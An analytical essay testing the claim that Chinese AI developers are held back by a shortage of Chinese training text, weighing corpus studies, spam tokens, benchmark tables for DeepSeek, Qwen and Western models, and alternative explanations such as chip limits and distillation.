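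Waight and colleagues point out that the matches outnumber documents from Chinese Wikipedia by about 41 to one, and those from Baidu by 16 to one. The ratios are high partly because CulturaX contains so little of either. Based on these ratios, Wikipedia supplied about 0.04% of the documents and Baidu about 0.1%, or roughly 56,000 and 145,000 of the 141 million documents whose web address is known. Baidu Baike alone has nearly 30 million entries, so a web crawl misses almost all of it. It also misses most of Chinese Wikipedia, but anyone can download that in full. A sensible developer adds Wikipedia separately, and the 41-to-one ratio then no longer applies.

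The propaganda affects what models say about politics. Waight and colleagues gave Llama 2, an American open model, extra training on the scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. This political slant is a serious problem, but the handicap claim is about ability. American companies also have this problem. Widely used commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases from their opening words, and Messing (2026), a co-author, found much higher rates in newer models.

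The evidence on spam also comes from an American model. Developers usually build a model's list of tokens by repeatedly merging the neighbouring pieces of text that occur together most often in a sample, so a phrase that spammers repeat often enough can become a single token. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, researchers found that more than 90 of its 100 longest Chinese tokens came from spam sites, mostly for pornography and gambling. Language Log's *OpenAI's Chinese problem* (2024) quotes a report on the discovery but wrongly says that such phrases made up 90% of the model's training text. As a reader replied, the sample that determines the tokens is separate from the text the model learns from.

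*Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined all of GPT-4o's Chinese tokens of three or more characters. It classed 773, or 46.6%, as polluted, a category that also includes some odd or useless phrases. GPT-4o could correctly explain only 43.7% of the polluted tokens, compared with 88.0% of normal ones. GPT-5 uses the same token list.

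Spam makes up a much smaller share of the training text itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues estimate that 2% to 3% of the Chinese content in mC4, one of the crawls that make up CulturaX, is polluted. On one otherwise normal news page, a single gambling phrase appears 67 times. The Chinese developers' token lists are also far cleaner than OpenAI's, with 1.00% of long Chinese tokens polluted for Qwen and 0.17% for DeepSeek. Either these developers filtered the web more carefully or they started with better text. Either way, spam was a bigger problem for OpenAI, and GPT-4o was still among the strongest models of its time.

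### Do the platforms' owners have the best models?

DeepSeek's success suggests that locked text is not decisive, since Tencent and ByteDance would otherwise be expected to have better models than companies without a platform. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund and has no social network, search engine or video app. In January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before answering, which rivalled OpenAI's best public model. DeepSeek had no special access to Tencent's data island, the largest in China, yet in February Tencent added R1 to Yuanbao and began testing it in WeChat's search.

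ByteDance was closer. Its Doubao 1.5 Pro came out within days of R1, and in ByteDance's own tests it matched or slightly outperformed V3, the general model on which DeepSeek had built R1. One would expect a larger lead if Douyin's data were a great advantage.

By early 2026 Doubao was the most popular chatbot in China, with about 163 million monthly users, according to the Asia Society. But owning a platform helps a company reach users whatever the quality of its model. Michigan Public (2026) reported that ByteDance has built Doubao into Douyin, and that Tencent has built Yuanbao into WeChat and connected it to WeChat's payment system. DeepSeek, which was still developing its own models and had reached V4, had no such platform. Even if Doubao was the better model by then, ByteDance's text would be only one possible reason, because the company also had far more money for chips and staff.

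Tencent's weak showing in 2025 may also have come from having less able researchers, or from the caution that Lin says platform companies tend to have. Tencent may also have trained on very little WeChat text, for legal reasons or for fear of upsetting users, in which case we can learn less from the comparison about how useful that text is. And DeepSeek may have trained on plenty of WeChat articles anyway, since other sites often repost the popular ones. Still, the comparison makes it hard to argue that a Chinese company needs privileged access to a platform to build a leading model.

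WeChat's articles may be more useful to Tencent for search than for training. Tencent's chatbot, Yuanbao, can search them while answering a question, even when it is using DeepSeek's model. Rivals without that access are at a disadvantage on recent Chinese news or products, and training on more Chinese text would not remove that disadvantage.

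## Whether Qwen and DeepSeek show the predicted weakness

Alibaba, the maker of Qwen, published a white paper on training data in 2024 in which Fu and colleagues argue that a shortage of Chinese text is not an important constraint on China's large models. They quote the familiar 1.3% figure and give two reasons why it matters less than it seems. Objective facts are the same in any language, so good machine translation can make up for missing Chinese text. Developers can also choose the order in which a model learns its languages. Alibaba's research academy did this when it adapted Llama 2 for South-East Asia, training the model first on English, Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian, and then on languages with much less text, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese. The white paper gives no test scores for the result, so we can't judge from this example how well the method works.

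Like 王 and 智, Fu and colleagues make an exception for text that expresses Chinese values, because a translation keeps the outlook of its source. Libraries have digitised fewer than 30% of China's ancient books, and Fu and colleagues add that overreliance on deleting online content has left little good public text of this kind. This again concerns a model's outlook more than its ability.

Alibaba sells Qwen and would not want customers to think the model was trained on inadequate text. But it also wants looser rules on training data. Fu and colleagues argue for such rules later in the same white paper, and there they say that a shortage of data does limit China's efforts to catch up to some extent.

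The models' results are better evidence. A shortage of Chinese text could weaken a model's general abilities (such as mathematics and programming), its command of Chinese, or its knowledge of Chinese facts and culture. If the claim is right, Chinese models should do worst on Chinese language and knowledge, where English text helps least.

### How much carries over from English

Jan Leike's 2023 remark about OpenAI's InstructGPT models was early evidence that skills transfer between languages. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) tests such transfer under controlled conditions. The researchers trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B, a small Qwen model, in different languages and tested them in up to 14 languages. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good answers.

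On very difficult tasks that Qwen3-8B had not been trained on, training in English raised its English score by 1.7 percentage points and its Chinese score by 1.4. Training in Chinese raised the Chinese score by 1.1 or 0.9 points, depending on the reward. These differences are small, but they don't suggest that a model needs this kind of training in Chinese to reason better in Chinese. The model's pretraining data already included a great deal of Chinese, as did that of OpenAI's models, so the experiment cannot show how much Chinese a model needs in pretraining.

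Transfer seems less reliable when a model is still learning from raw text. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on several collections of mathematical text. The mostly English collections barely improved the model's mathematics in Chinese and may have harmed it, while DeepSeek's own collection, mainly in English and Chinese, improved its mathematics in both languages. But DeepSeek's collection was also several times larger and, by the company's account, of higher quality, so language may not have been the main cause.

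*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) separates language from knowledge more clearly by comparing V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mainly on English. DeepSeek tested both models before any chatbot training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in English (MMLU) | 84.4 | 87.1 |
| Reading comprehension in Chinese (C3) | 79.7 | 78.6 |
| Working out what Chinese pronouns refer to (CLUEWSC) | 83.0 | 82.7 |
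| Exam questions in Chinese (C-Eval) | 72.5 | 90.1 |
| Classical Chinese poetry (CCPM) | 78.6 | 92.0 |

Llama, the American model, did about as well as DeepSeek's V3 on Chinese comprehension but far worse on Chinese exams and poetry. The fourth premise therefore looks roughly right about knowledge of China and mostly wrong about command of the language, at least once a model has been trained on a moderate amount of Chinese text.

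### What the models read

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, most of them English and Chinese. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, twice as many as Qwen2.5, in 119 languages and dialects, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the larger V4 model, V4-Pro, was trained on 33 trillion tokens, and that DeepSeek collected more multilingual text than before to capture little-known facts from different cultures. Neither company reports the share of each language in these datasets.

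Some smaller Chinese developers have disclosed slightly more. Wang, Jo and Mimno (2025), in *Do Chinese models speak Chinese languages?*, collected what each developer had published. InternLM2's developers reported that English and Chinese web pages together made up 86.46% of their data, and Yi's developers took 80% of theirs from Common Crawl. Alibaba has since disclosed less. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) notes that by November the company had not posted a technical report on its Qwen3.8 models to the usual research archive. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reported that Alibaba also kept the parameters of Qwen4-Max private, unlike those of earlier flagships.

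The simplified Chinese part of HPLT, at about 3 trillion tokens, would make up only 8% of Qwen3's corpus if Alibaba used it once. Either Alibaba had much more Chinese text than the open corpora contain, or most of Qwen3's training data was in other languages or computer code. In both cases, Alibaba assembled more than twice as much text as Meta used for Llama 3.1, despite the small size of the open Chinese web.

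Much of the growth came from material that is not included in counts of web pages. Alibaba's team used one model to extract the text from PDF documents and another to clean it up, which produced trillions more tokens.

### Results in Chinese

Wang and colleagues tested small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from Chinese and Western developers. They first measured how well each model predicted 997 English sentences and their translations, using the −log p penalty that developers use in training. They divided the total penalty for the English by the total for the translation, a ratio known as information parity. It is higher when a model predicts the translation nearly as well as the English.

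Every Chinese model had a higher ratio than every Western one in Mandarin written in simplified characters. A model that is bad at English would also get a high ratio, so the result needs support from another test. On 900 multiple-choice reading questions in Mandarin, the Chinese models again did better on average than the Western ones, although Google's Gemma 2 had the highest score.

The two groups performed similarly in other languages, with a correlation of 0.93 between their average information parity scores. Both did badly in China's minority languages. All the models struggled to identify Kazakh in the Arabic script used in China, and only Llama 3, an American model, could recognise Uyghur. These languages really do have little text, and the models fail in them much as the fourth premise predicts, wherever their developers are based.

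Larger models show no weakness in written Chinese either. DeepSeek compared V4-Pro with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which it considered the best outside model for Chinese writing. V4-Pro won 62.7% of comparisons on everyday writing tasks and lost 34.1%, and it won 77.5% on the quality of creative writing. But on the hardest creative prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 beat V4-Pro by 52.0% to 45.9%. These are DeepSeek's own tests, and a company may prefer the style it has trained its model to produce. Even on tests that favored it, though, a model trained on too little good Chinese prose would be unlikely to do this well.

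Developers often test a model's knowledge with *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), a set of short factual questions in Chinese whose answers do not change over time. DeepSeek reported scores on both this test and SimpleQA, a similar test in English. In 2026 it used a revised version of the English test, so the English scores are comparable only within the same year.

| Model | Year of test | English facts (% correct) | Chinese facts (% correct) |
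|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 24.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 38.2 | 59.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 28.4 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 17.1 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2024 | 9.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2026 | 75.6 | 85.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 57.9 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | 45.3 | 76.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 46.2 | 76.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 (Chinese) | 2026 | 36.9 | 75.9 |
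| GLM-5.1 (Chinese) | 2026 | 38.1 | 75.0 |

DeepSeek's V3 was 13.3 points behind GPT-4o on English facts and 5.5 points ahead on Chinese ones. The handicap claim predicts the reverse. DeepSeek explained that it had spent more of V3's training tokens on Chinese knowledge. This supports the idea that knowledge depends on text in the relevant language, but also shows that DeepSeek could find enough Chinese text to beat the American models in its tests.

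By 2026 Gemini led on both tests, so Chinese companies don't automatically have an advantage in Chinese facts. V4-Pro was close behind Gemini in Chinese but far behind in English. Kimi and GLM were also nearly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude in Chinese but well behind them in English. Some of the gaps may be smaller in Chinese because the test is easier, which would raise every model's score and bring the scores closer together, but that would not explain why V3 overtook GPT-4o.

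### General ability in 2026

The best Chinese models usually score a little below the best American ones on mathematics, programming and other general tests. DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro scored 87.5% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in many subjects, which matched GPT-5.4 but was 3.5 points below Gemini. V4-Pro had the highest score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but correctly answered 37.7% of the expert questions in Humanity's Last Exam, against Gemini's 44.4%. DeepSeek estimated that its model's reasoning was about three to six months behind that of the best models.

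In May 2026 Alibaba Cloud reported that Qwen3.7-Max had scored 41.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 40% for Claude Opus 4.6. In August Alibaba (2026) announced that Qwen3.8-Max ranked fifth in Text Arena, where people vote on answers from competing models. In November Alibaba's figures placed Qwen4-Max near the top of coding tests and ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (Deccan Chronicle, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, 2026).

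### Why American models are still ahead

The handicap claim could explain a lag of several months, but a shortage of Chinese text should produce the largest gaps in Chinese, and DeepSeek's results show larger gaps elsewhere. V4-Pro trailed Gemini by 17.7 points on English facts and 1.5 on Chinese ones. It also trailed GPT-5.4 by 7.2 points on Terminal Bench, which tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, a skill that access to WeChat's articles would do little to improve.

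Limited access to advanced chips fits this pattern better. Larger models retain more of their training text, but they need more computing power to train and run. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion, on almost the same amount of text. V4-Pro answered 57.9% of the English factual questions and 84.4% of the Chinese ones correctly, while V4-Flash answered 34.1% and 78.9%. Size may also be why Llama 3.1 405B, despite its mainly English training, answered slightly more Chinese factual questions correctly than the much smaller Qwen2.5-72B.

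Chinese executives have also pointed to chips. In July 2024 Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In November 2026 Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that the next Qwen was training on the company's own chips. He expected extra capacity in 2027 and 2028 to make the pace of new models "more controllable", according to Global Times' *Alibaba says next-gen Qwen trained on in-house chips* (2026). This suggests that computing capacity now limits how regularly Alibaba can produce new models. Wu also has a commercial interest in emphasizing chips, because he has them to sell.

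The chips explanation also has a weakness, because a chip shortage evidently does not prevent a company from nearly catching up. DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million hours of processor time on the H800, a chip that Nvidia had cut down to comply with American export rules, and the model still came close to GPT-4o. But the 2.788 million hours exclude earlier experiments, and a company with fewer chips can try fewer ideas before its final run.

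Another reply is that Chinese developers were short of text but found a substitute, possibly distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. Distillation could also explain why a follower stays a few months behind the leader. It cannot easily explain V3's lead over GPT-4o in Chinese factual knowledge, because V3 could hardly have learned from GPT-4o facts that GPT-4o could not supply.

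Developers also distil their own models. Alibaba used older Qwen models to generate trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, and code for Qwen3. If such artificial text works, a shortage of human-written Chinese is less of a handicap than claimed. Developers also use distillation to save computing power. Alibaba's team found that smaller Qwen3 models learned better, and with less computation, from a larger model's answers than from reinforcement learning. Heavy use of distillation may therefore reflect a shortage of chips as much as a shortage of text.

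*OpenCSG Chinese Corpus* (Yu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct experimental support for the claim, by showing that better Chinese text improves a small model. The researchers had a Qwen model rate a million Chinese documents for educational value from 0 to 5, then used the ratings to train a smaller program to score the rest. They discarded near-duplicates and everything that scored below 3, which left 89 million documents, or about 200 billion tokens. In a later and larger pool of open Chinese text, only 17.5% of documents scored above 3.

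Yu and colleagues trained one model with 2 billion parameters on the filtered text and another on a random sample of the unfiltered pool, using roughly 50 billion tokens for each. The model trained on filtered text did clearly better on two sets of Chinese exam questions, C-Eval and CMMLU, though it scored below 40% on both, and guessing would give 25%. A third model, trained on artificial textbooks and stories, did only a little better than the one trained on the random sample, which suggests that artificial text can't always replace real text. Yu and colleagues blame the artificial text's repetitive style and formatting.

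The experiment compares equal amounts of good and poor Chinese text, so it provides evidence for better filtering but little evidence about whether there is too little text overall. The same team later more than doubled its filtered collection, to 420 billion tokens, but lacked the computing power to train a model on it.
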